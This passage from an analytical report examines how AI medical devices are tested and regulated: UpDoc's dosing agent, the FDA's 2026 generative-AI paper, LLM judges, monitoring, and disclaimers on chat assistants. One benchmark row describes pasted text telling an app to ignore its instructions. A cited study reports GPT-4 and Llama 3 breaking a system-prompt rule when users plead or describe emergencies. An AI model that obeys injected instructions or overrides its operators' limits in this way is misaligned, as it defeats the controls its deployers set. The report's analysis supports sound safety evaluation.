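This evidence suits the calculation well because the clinician's plan is an exact test oracle. A tester can enter any set of readings and check the resulting dose against the plan. To test the conversation, the tester also has to know whether the agent understood what the patient meant, and patients can describe the same symptom in many ways. The company may have tested this thoroughly as part of its software validation, but the published summary includes no measure of it.

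### Changes approved in advance

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for UpDoc. A PCCP lists future changes to a device and the tests each must pass. If a change stays within the plan and passes, the company can release it without a new 510(k) application. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application.

The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five. The company's summary, which the FDA published with the clearance letter, also lists five.

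| Category | Examples from the FDA's summary | Limit in the company's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target glucose range, number of readings averaged, maximum dose a clinician can set, symptoms that count as low blood sugar | Clinical decision logic stays the same |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dosing ranges | Formulations and their configuration tables |
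| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales | New options stay within the cleared dosing logic |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin text, new layouts | Safety-critical steps stay the same |
| Data entry | New glucose monitors, health apps, voice commands | Required types and quality of data stay the same |

For every category, the company must test individual pieces of software and how they work together, and repeat earlier tests to check that nothing else has broken. All of these tests must pass. The same inputs must still always produce the same dose. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. Clinical experts also review the changes, and the company evaluates how people use them when the risk is high enough.

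A 100% pass rate is a sensible requirement for a calculation, because any deviation from the clinician's rule is an error, though its value depends on which tests the company writes. The same pass rate is weaker evidence for speech, because testers can only sample the ways people talk. If the agent correctly records 300 spoken readings out of 300, up to 1% of readings could still be wrong. At that rate, a patient who reports one reading a day would have three or four wrong entries a year.

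Some of the permitted changes are larger than their category suggests. Carbohydrate counting adds a new calculation, although the core clinical decisions must stay the same. The FDA's examples of language support concern written instructions and the app's interface, but if the agent also had to converse in Mandarin, it could make mistakes that no test in English would reveal.

None of the five categories mentions replacing the model behind the agent. The company would have to assess that change separately and decide whether it needed a new application. ASTM's drafters wanted the reverse for aircraft, so that developers could upgrade the complex function freely without changing the components around it. That works when the monitor has its own sensors. UpDoc's calculation is less independent because it may get readings and symptoms only from the agent.

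### Wrong inputs to a correct calculation

Suppose a clinician's plan raises the insulin dose when the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL. A patient has readings of 122, 115 and 125, which average about 121, so the dose should stay the same. If the agent records "one fifteen" as 150, the average becomes 132 and the software raises the dose. A test of the dosing logic would still pass, because the software applied the plan exactly to the recorded readings.

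The default 20% limit reduces the harm from one such mistake, but errors can accumulate. Three 20% increases would raise a dose of 20 units to almost 35. Boeing's original MCAS had a similar weakness, since it limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total from repeated activations. In UpDoc, the clinician also sets a maximum dose, which limits the total increase.

A limit on the dose does not help if the agent records a reading of 60 as 160. The patient has low blood sugar and may need to eat something sweet at once, but the software would not give that instruction based on the recorded value. It also cannot lock in response to a symptom that the patient mentioned but the agent did not record. When patients receive their instructions through the agent, it may misstate a correctly computed dose.

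ASTM's input manager addresses this kind of problem by checking data before the monitor or fallback uses them. A simple range check would accept both 115 and 150, so the input manager would need a second source to compare against. UpDoc can take readings directly from a connected glucose meter, which removes the conversation from that step. Symptoms are harder to check because the patient is usually the only source.

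### Hazards without a measurement or a fallback

A monitor protects only against hazards that somebody has listed and that it can detect in time. The taxiing monitors measure the distance from the centreline, but an aircraft that follows the line perfectly can still hit a truck parked on it. Preventing that would require a monitor that recognises vehicles, which might have to be another neural network. Cofer (2020) raises the potential problem that monitors and backups may be no easier to verify than the network they protect. For IDx-DR, a monitor that could detect wrong diagnoses would have to be better at diagnosis than the device itself.

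The fallback must also be safe when the monitor triggers it. Stopping usually works on a taxiway, but it may be dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, and an aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all. UpDoc's lock prevents the software from raising a dose when a patient has an unexplained symptom, but the patient still has diabetes and may need a clinician to decide what to do next.

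A more cautious monitor makes the complex component less useful. In ASTM's discussion of ground-collision avoidance, pilots find the system a nuisance that stops them doing their job if it intervenes too early, but if it intervenes too late, small errors can take the aircraft past a safety limit.

Even when a monitor's false-alarm rate is low, most of its interventions can be needless. A monitor that checks a network once a second and wrongly intervenes on one check in 10,000 will intervene needlessly about every 2.8 hours. If the network really misbehaves once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 360 needless interventions for every necessary one. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several bad checks in a row before the monitor intervenes, but it then reacts more slowly and needs a wider safety margin.

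UpDoc's rule about symptoms has a similar drawback. Read literally, it would lock the app when a patient mentions a sore throat that the clinician's plan does not cover. The clinician can add common symptoms to the plan, but has to decide in advance how the app should respond to each one. A better agent might record readings more accurately and persuade more patients to report them, but the fixed dosing rule would prevent it from acting on a pattern that called for a different dose.

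## The FDA's proposal to test generative devices as clinicians are tested

UpDoc's conversational agent cannot choose a dose, but other devices may let a generative model give its own medical advice. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, which use models that produce new text, images or other content resembling the data they learned from. The FDA suggested evaluating these devices roughly the way doctors are evaluated, with an exam, observed practice and further checks during use.

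The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states on the page that introduces the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing to change how it regulates these devices or telling companies what evidence to submit. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and they may now wait months or years for it. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

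### Inputs that nobody can list

The FDA described the problem in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee that November. People can type almost anything into a device that accepts free text, and a small change in phrasing can change its answer. The agency called it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". If a patient can mention or omit each of 20 symptoms, there are more than a million combinations, before allowing for wording, order, age or other illnesses.

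When there are many possible inputs, testers normally sample them, as the IDx-DR trial sampled patients. In 2026 the FDA added that representative sampling of a generative device's inputs and outputs may be impractical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Before release, nobody has a record of what people will ask the device. In a conversation, each message a user sends also depends on the device's last reply, so conversations with one version may not represent conversations with the next.

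The briefing gives the example of an app in which a patient enters a herb and a drug and reads about known interactions between them. The FDA generally does not enforce its device rules against such low-risk software. A generative version with the same stated purpose might direct the patient to a different combination or invent an interaction. Either output would fall outside the intended use its maker declared. The FDA also warned that a generative device may raise different questions of safety from an older device with the same intended use, which would rule out the 510(k) route.

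Outputs can be just as hard to score. An FDA presentation at the meeting used the example of a device that writes a report on a chest X-ray. The clinician's report used for comparison said that the fluid around the right lung was unchanged. A device that receives only one image cannot detect whether the fluid has changed, so a test that compared the wording of the two reports would give it a higher score for guessing "unchanged".

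According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, committee members advised the FDA to consider how often a device makes things up, its sensitivity and specificity for each task, and how people without clinical training use it. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative devices that diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. According to Mondaq, it recommended randomised trials with long follow-up, measuring patients' symptoms and how well they function in daily life. Such trials measure whether patients get better, so nobody has to decide what a therapy chatbot should say at each moment. But such trials are slow, and the developer may have to repeat them after changing the model.

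### Placing a device on the risk grid

The 2026 paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis describes how independently a function acts, and the other how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the four steps on the first axis:

- information that does not direct the user, such as a score for the risk of heart disease;
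- information that directs action, such as advice to seek emergency care;
- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

A more independent device is not always riskier. In the FDA's examples of devices that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Among devices that only provide information, one that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, but one that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high.

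The FDA would judge what a device does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make its advice less directive. It might also rank a device as riskier if patients use it, since they are less able to spot a mistake. The law firm WSGR notes that the same output may carry different risks for a generalist and a specialist. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because one that begins with general information can end with a patient following instructions.

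Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is useful, but the grid says nothing about how often a device is wrong. The expected harm per use is roughly:

P(wrong output) × P(someone acts on it) × harm if they do

A device's place on the grid reflects the last two terms, and the first has to come from tests. Covington points out that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. The paper also leaves open which generative functions count as medical devices.

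For example, the intended use of an imaginary app might be to advise adults with new symptoms whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor within a day or treat themselves at home. Because it directs action, its users are patients, and bad advice could kill someone, it would rank as high on the grid as advice can.

### Ten elements to test

The FDA calls the exam stage benchmarking. Developers would run large numbers of tests on the device as they intend to sell it, without involving patients. A good score for the underlying model alone would not be enough, because instructions, safeguards and the user interface also affect what the device does. Innolitics lists the ten elements, and developers would choose among them according to intended use and risk. The right-hand column applies them to the imaginary app.

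| Element | A possible test of the symptom app |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A user reports heartburn, then mentions pain in the left arm. Count the replies before the app advises calling an ambulance |
| Staying within scope | A user begs the app to prescribe opioids, or pastes in text telling it to ignore its instructions |
| Calibration and deferring to clinicians | Describe symptoms that fit several illnesses and check that the app does not sound certain |
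| Clinical knowledge | Check advice against current guidelines, including for pregnant users |
| Gathering information | Leave out a vital symptom and see whether the app asks about it |
| Quantities and measurements | Enter a temperature in Fahrenheit, or one no living person could have |
| Communication | Ask people with limited reading skills to explain the advice in their own words |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeat a case many times, reworded and with the symptoms in a different order |
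| Performance across groups | Give the same case in different dialects |
| Agentic competence, if the device can take actions | Make the appointment-booking service fail and check that the app notices |

The FDA would count excessive caution as a failure too. Suppose 10,000 people use the app and 2% of them have an emergency. If it recognises 99% of emergencies and reassures 80% of everyone else, it misses two emergencies and sends 1,960 people to hospital unnecessarily. Only about 9% of the people it sends need to be there. An app that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, so the acceptance criteria have to limit unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies.

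Developers would set their methods and criteria before testing. Lenz objects that acceptance criteria should follow from design inputs, the requirements that engineers start from, and that the FDA's paper does not explain how to write these for a device whose outputs vary. She says the paper should arguably have addressed this before discussing risk and testing. The ten elements organise the search for evidence, but somebody still has to establish what the Overarching Properties call Intent by deciding what good advice is. For the symptom app, that person must decide how many needless hospital visits to accept for each heart attack recognised.

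### Tests that need no right answer

For some elements, testers can check a relation between outputs, as with the runway image shifted by ten pixels. Engineers call this a metamorphic test. For example, a device that calculates doses by body weight must give the same dose whether the weight is entered in pounds or kilograms.

Suppose the correct dose of a medicine is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A child who weighs 44 pounds weighs about 20 kilograms and should receive 200 milligrams. If the device reads 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, it recommends 440 milligrams. A tester can find this fault without knowing the correct dose by giving the weight once in pounds and once in kilograms and comparing the answers. But if the device converts the weight correctly and wrongly uses 15 milligrams per kilogram, it will recommend 300 milligrams both times and pass.

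One matching pair of answers is also weak evidence when a device can answer the same question differently each time. If it misreads pounds in one conversation in 50, testers who run a single pair will miss the fault 98% of the time. By the rule of three, they need about 150 matching pairs to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of pairs disagree.

A relation between outputs can be an inequality as well as an equality. For example, adding "and the pain has spread to my left arm" must never make the symptom app's advice less urgent, while rewriting a message in another dialect should leave the advice unchanged. Changing the user's age may change the advice, because a good doctor might advise a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old differently. Testers therefore need clinical knowledge to decide which relations should hold, but deciding that is far easier than writing down the right advice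 for every patient.

### Panels, median clinicians and machine judges

The FDA suggests comparing the device with clinicians when an open-ended question has no single right answer. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options for the comparison: a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice".

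These options can set very different standards. If three clinicians each judge 90% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, their majority is right in 97% of cases. A device that is right 93% of the time would be more accurate than the typical clinician but less accurate than the panel. If the panel's consensus also serves as the test oracle, the device can never score higher than the panel, because every disagreement counts as an error by the device. Comparing the device with a median clinician avoids this, but testers then need some other way to determine who was right, such as what later happened to the patient.

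The FDA also asks whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists, and whether to consider the care a patient would otherwise receive. IDx-DR benefited from the latter comparison, since many of its patients would have had no eye examination. For the symptom app, the realistic alternative may be a search engine or a long wait for an appointment.

Comparisons with clinicians can require many cases. Suppose clinicians misjudge 5% of emergencies, and the developer wants to show that the app is no more than two percentage points worse. If the two are equally good, a standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance of showing this requires about 1,900 emergencies assessed by the app and as many assessed by clinicians. If the permitted difference is five points, about 300 each are enough. The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes and has not chosen a permitted difference.

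Someone must then mark thousands of free-text answers. The FDA suggests using adjudicators who are independent of the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model, and writes that this would "still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", or large language model. Innolitics reads this as accepting LLM judges, but that goes further than the paper, which sets no policy. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services for AI devices and has been asking the FDA to accept machine judges since 2024. It suggests that experts mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and that a model trained on those marked reports mark the rest.

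The saving would be real, but the judge has to be checked carefully. In its 2024 proposal to the FDA, Innolitics suggested that people audit the judge, which would pass if they agreed with more than 95% of its decisions. If a device fails in only 1% of cases, a useless judge that approves every answer would pass this audit, because it would be right 99% of the time. Auditors therefore need to give the judge many answers that they know are wrong.

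A judge's false alarms can also swamp rare failures. Suppose the judge catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. For a device that fails 1% of the time, it will report:

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8%

More than two-thirds of the reported failures would be false. Testers can correct the total if they know the judge's error rates precisely, but if the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 2%, the same report would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 2.3%. Having experts review every answer the judge rejects would remove the false alarms at modest cost, but it wouldn't catch the failures the judge missed. A judge trained on text similar to the device's may also make the same mistakes, even if another company developed it.

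### From the exam to patients

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real clinical use. It therefore proposes a second stage, clinical confirmation, and lists five forms of it in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. A low-risk device might need only one of the early forms, and the agency does not think every device needs a prospective clinical study.

| Form | What developers do | Difficulty for the symptom app |
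|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on inputs from past patients | Old records cannot answer the app's follow-up questions |
| Shadow deployment | Run it alongside real care and hide its outputs | Patients cannot reply to advice they never see |
| Standardised patient interactions | Have trained actors play patients | Actors may describe symptoms more clearly than frightened people do |
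| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its outputs in real cases | They may not learn what later happened to the patient |
| Prospective study | Follow patients who use it, sometimes in a randomised trial | Emergencies are rare, so the study must be large |

The early forms are much better suited to a device that reads an image and writes a report than to one that holds a conversation. For the symptom app, actors are probably the most informative option before a prospective study, because they can answer the app's questions and the testers know which illness each actor is portraying. A prospective study would be expensive because of its size. By the rule of three, showing that the app misses fewer than 1% of emergencies takes about 300 emergencies without a miss. If 2% of users have an emergency, the study would need about 15,000 participants.

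Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation. She considers the proposed methods reasonable and notes that they have been used for other kinds of device. The comparison with doctors therefore matters mainly for what it would let the FDA conclude from a limited test.

### The licensing analogy

Innolitics lists three academic proposals as the basis for the comparison with clinicians: work by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), work by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026). In its press release, the FDA describes its approach as inspired "at a high level" by how doctors train and qualify.

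The argument begins with medical boards, which test doctors on only a sample of the cases they will meet. The public accepts the result. If that is reasonable for doctors, an incomplete test cannot by itself be a reason to reject a device.

A sample is useful only if success on it predicts success elsewhere, and the analogy is weakest on this point. Human abilities tend to occur together. A student who can diagnose a heart attack from a written case has usually also learned to question a patient, recognise an emergency and convert pounds to kilograms, so examiners do not test each combination. A model learns differently and may have one of these abilities without the others. The FDA's ten elements partly address this problem by testing several abilities separately, but they cannot cover every combination that examiners take for granted in humans.

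Exams also depend on candidates not having seen the questions. A model may have been trained on a published benchmark without its developers knowing. If a model can answer 80% of new questions and has memorised 30% of the exam, it will score 86%. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret, as medical boards do with their questions.

The doctor who passes a test is the same person who later treats patients, but a model's developer can replace the model behind a device after testing, perhaps without telling the device's manufacturer. The FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks after such changes. It also proposes a voluntary confidential file in which model developers could describe their training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any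 medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers may have little reason to file one.

Doctors also differ from one another, so one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, and a second opinion may catch the mistake. Because every copy of a device has the same blind spot, an app that does better than the median clinician on average could still fail nearly everyone who describes a heart attack in an unusual way. Asking it again may not help them.

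Finally, a licensing board can discipline a doctor, and an injured patient can sue one. Digital Health Insights says it is unclear how the median-clinician standard would fit with liability for harm. Licensing a device would require a company that is accountable for the device's mistakes.

### Exam scores and real users

An early version of ChatGPT passed the US Medical Licensing Examination in 2023. The clearest evidence that such scores can mislead is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain by Bean, Payne and colleagues. The researchers gave participants descriptions of ten medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked.

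| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. They often left out important details and did not always follow the models' correct suggestions. The models' own results also support the objection about bundled abilities. A doctor who recognises a condition will usually know how urgent it is, but the models named a relevant condition far more often than they chose the right level of care.

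Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, but these simulated conversations did not predict the failures they saw with people. This matters because the FDA is considering using virtual patients to automate tests. Virtual patients could still expose many faults cheaply, but a developer would need some human participants to check that the results carry over to real patients.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now far behind the best available models. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current device would perform. The study is better evidence about test methods, because the models' high scores did not predict how people would perform when using them.

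Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The model's own score is therefore the wrong measure for a device intended to advise doctors. The FDA recognises this and suggests that the unit to test may sometimes be the clinician and the device together.

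### Less certainty before release

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks if companies monitor their devices more closely after approval, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Of the FDA's proposals, this one would have the greatest practical consequences. Companies could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in users, data or the underlying model. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of this work.

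Innolitics argues strongly for trading testing before release for monitoring afterward. A study before release covers one version of a device and one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is on sale and can reveal problems that nobody predicted. These are good reasons to monitor, but they do not show that monitoring can replace a test, because monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it.

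Suppose the symptom app gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and clinicians review 200 randomly chosen conversations a month. Even if they recognise every error, they have an 18% chance of seeing one in the first month, and finding one takes five months on average. If people hold 100,000 conversations a month, about 500 conversations will have included dangerous advice by then. Reviewing more conversations that mention chest pain would find the fault sooner, provided the fault involves chest pain.

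Monitoring also has a poor record. At the 2024 meeting, one speaker reminded the committee that radiologists had long used AI without an adequate way to monitor it, according to the FDA's minutes. A committee member asked what the agency should do about a device that works well at some hospitals and badly at others. Averaging the results of a large test before release could conceal this difference, even if the test included both kinds of hospital.

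Lenz writes that the FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already offered to accept later evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. Existing quality rules also tie new verification after release to design changes. A generative device's performance may drift even if its manufacturer changes nothing, so the FDA may have to revise those rules.

### Comments and legal authority

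When RAPS's *GenAI* reported on the responses, the FDA had received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. They argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a clinic cannot investigate, but less so for faults that appear only with a particular clinic's patients or procedures, as happened with IDx-DR in Karlsburg.

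The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, supports the grid but wants the FDA to refine it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products or drive investment abroad. It also insists that the framework should not extend to software outside the legal definition of a medical device.

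Respondents to earlier consultations disagreed about monitoring and outside testers. Healthcare Dive reports that when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted more reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules. According to RAPS, the trade group AdvaMed opposed using independent laboratories to oversee generative products because the laboratories might duplicate the FDA's work or misjudge a product they did not understand. If the FDA accepts that objection, it will need another way to keep test questions secret and adjudicators independent.

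The agency has deliberately left open whether the law already allows everything in the paper. Lenz thinks the tests before release fit within existing processes but that some of the monitoring may need new powers. Other lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. The agency can argue that a competency test is only evidence about a product, however much it resembles a medical exam. That argument is harder to defend if passing lets a device practise across many areas of medicine without a doctor.

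The FDA may begin to apply parts of the proposal before anyone settles these questions. Covington notes that the FDA approved the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. A company with a narrow generative device could likewise agree with the agency on benchmarks and a comparison group for its application, and later applicants could follow that example.

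## A general-purpose assistant with no declared function

The FDA's discussion paper covers products that their makers sell as medical devices, but many people take their symptoms, test results and questions about medicines to an ordinary chat assistant. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the research, reports that the public increasingly relies on these assistants for clinical decisions, although developers tell users not to. ECRI, an American non-profit that studies healthcare safety, put the misuse of chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It named ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. No regulator has had to decide whether these assistants' medical advice is good enough, because their makers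 do not offer them as medical devices.

### How American law decides what an assistant is for

American law counts a product as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. The maker's claims usually determine the intended use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, say the FDA does not regulate language models because most carry disclaimers.

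A disclaimer may not settle a product's intended use, because the FDA can also infer that use from the product's design and distribution. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the agency should regulate ChatGPT Health, the part of OpenAI's chatbot meant for health questions, because its intended use already includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. The argument is stronger for a dedicated health feature than for the plain assistant, whose design does not suggest any particular use.

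*General Wellness*, one of two relevant guidance documents the FDA issued in January 2026, covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness, such as apps that encourage sleep or exercise. The agency does not intend to examine these products. Such a product may suggest that a check by a health professional could help, but when it does so it may not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment. If a user tells an assistant that their blood pressure is 150 over 95, almost any useful answer will mention high blood pressure and compare the reading with a clinical threshold. A wellness app that answered this way would fall outside the policy, because the FDA considers an app's functions as well as its advertising.

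The other document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software for health professionals Congress has excluded from the definition of a device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the conditions, including that the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Device functions meant for patients or caregivers remain under the FDA's existing policies, so answering a parent's question about a feverish child cannot qualify for this exclusion.

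However, the assistant is not a device merely because it falls outside both documents. The documents exempt products from rules that might otherwise apply, and an assistant with an effective disclaimer may never come under those rules. Two products could therefore give a patient identical advice, and only the one whose maker claimed a medical purpose would need approval.

### Intended purpose in Europe

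How European medical device law treats a product also depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on chatbots for patients, argues that a product's name matters less than its role. A chatbot sold as an "AI doctor" may count as a health educator if it gives only general information, while one with a modest name may take on a clinical role. Regulators typically assess a chatbot with several roles by its highest-risk intended use. By that rule, an assistant that answers everything would need a strict assessment, but only if its maker intends the medical role. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, want stronger safeguards for language models that imitate therapists, and their title implies that such products should be judged by their behaviour.

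The European Union's AI Act separates systems with an intended purpose from general-purpose models. It defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The rules for high-risk systems depend largely on this purpose. A "general-purpose AI model" is one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties do not require a provider to show that the model answers medical questions correctly.

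The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to publish their training-data summaries, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Neither postponement would change much for a chat assistant whose maker declares no high-risk purpose.

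### Telling a model not to act as a device

A disclaimer would matter more if the model followed it. Weissman and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and Llama 3 in 2024. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not give a specific diagnosis or directive, especially in an emergency. They then asked it about preventive care, and then about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from an intern who did not know what to do. In a second version, they also gave the models 48 examples from FDA guidance of what does and does not count as a device.

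The table shows how often the final answers were device-like.

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama 3, rules only | Llama 3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The researchers ran five scenarios five times each, so every percentage comes from only 25 answers, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. GPT-4's result in emergencies is still clear. The models broke the rule without being tricked, and the examples did not reliably help. Llama 3 also began some device-like answers about preventive care, which a user could have read before the model replaced them with a refusal.

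Both models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. More recent studies have examined what models recommend but have not tested this rule. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited recommendations for mental health problems. The models cited the FDA in 30% of answers about medication, and across all answers, the word after "FDA" was "approved" or "cleared" about nine times in ten. They usually recognised when a person under temporary stress or recently bereaved probably needed no treatment, though they still recommended apps. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, a chatbot frequently recommended a treatment while warning about side effects and cautioning patients against using it on their own. An answer can therefore direct a patient towards a treatment while disclaiming responsibility for it.

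### What EASA leaves outside certification

Aviation authorities also begin with the function. EASA suggests that they ask an applicant what high-level task a system will support, what decisions it may influence, and what people should not use it for. The maker of a general-purpose assistant would struggle to answer even the first question.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI for comment. According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the paper covers "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. According to the post, the paper places artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task, outside "the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

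This sentence sets the scope of a draft that has no legal force, and it is not a finding about any product. The draft explicitly covers language models and allows the use of off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. The same model could therefore be within EASA's scope as a maintenance aid and outside it as a general-purpose assistant. Today's chat assistants may not count as artificial general intelligence, but without a specific job and context they do not fit the description of narrow AI either.

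### The argument against an acceptance test

Three premises suggest that nobody can give such an assistant an acceptance test:

1. An acceptance test needs a criterion, fixed in advance, that separates a pass from a fail.
2. A criterion needs a declared function or property to apply to.
3. A general-purpose assistant has no declared function.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Even ACAS X, which had no absolute safety target, had to perform at least as well as TCAS. The second premise is also hard to deny. A sensitivity of 75% was a meaningful minimum for IDx-DR only because eye specialists had defined the disease it had to find.

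A developer might dispute the third premise by declaring that the assistant's function is to help with whatever the user asks, but this gives testers no oracle and no set of cases to sample. Some developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. These can settle when a model should refuse a request or admit uncertainty, but they do not contain the answer to every factual question a user might ask, such as the correct dose of a medicine.

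Even if all three premises are true, they rule out only a test of whether the assistant performs its function. The second premise also allows a criterion based on a property, and an assistant can have properties without a declared function. Ruling out every acceptance test would require a further premise, that no property worth testing applies across so many tasks. A developer can also make the third premise false by declaring a function.

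### Restricting the assistant to a declared domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable without declared limits on its use, because it has too many possible applications and each brings its own hazards. She recommends declaring the conditions in which an AI system will be used, called its operational design domain, as makers of self-driving cars do, and analysing the hazards within it. She also distinguishes safety from a model's agreement with its developers' intentions, since a model can do what they intended and still hurt someone.

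Aviation companies are exploring such restricted uses. At an EASA (2025) event, Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model. Testers could present such an assistant with past faults whose causes are already established and check whether its suggestions would have led technicians to the right cause. They could also check each suggestion against the maintenance manual.

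The model inside a restricted product can still do things outside its declared use. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this conflicts with European medical device law, which expects a provider to define, estimate and control a product's risks. Weissman and colleagues' experiment shows that an instruction may do little to keep a model within its declared use. The limits of that use can also be unclear. *Reaching the last mile?* notes that "general" health advice is hard to define. For example, the maker of a chatbot meant to support stroke survivors must foresee their other illnesses and the treatments that would harm them.

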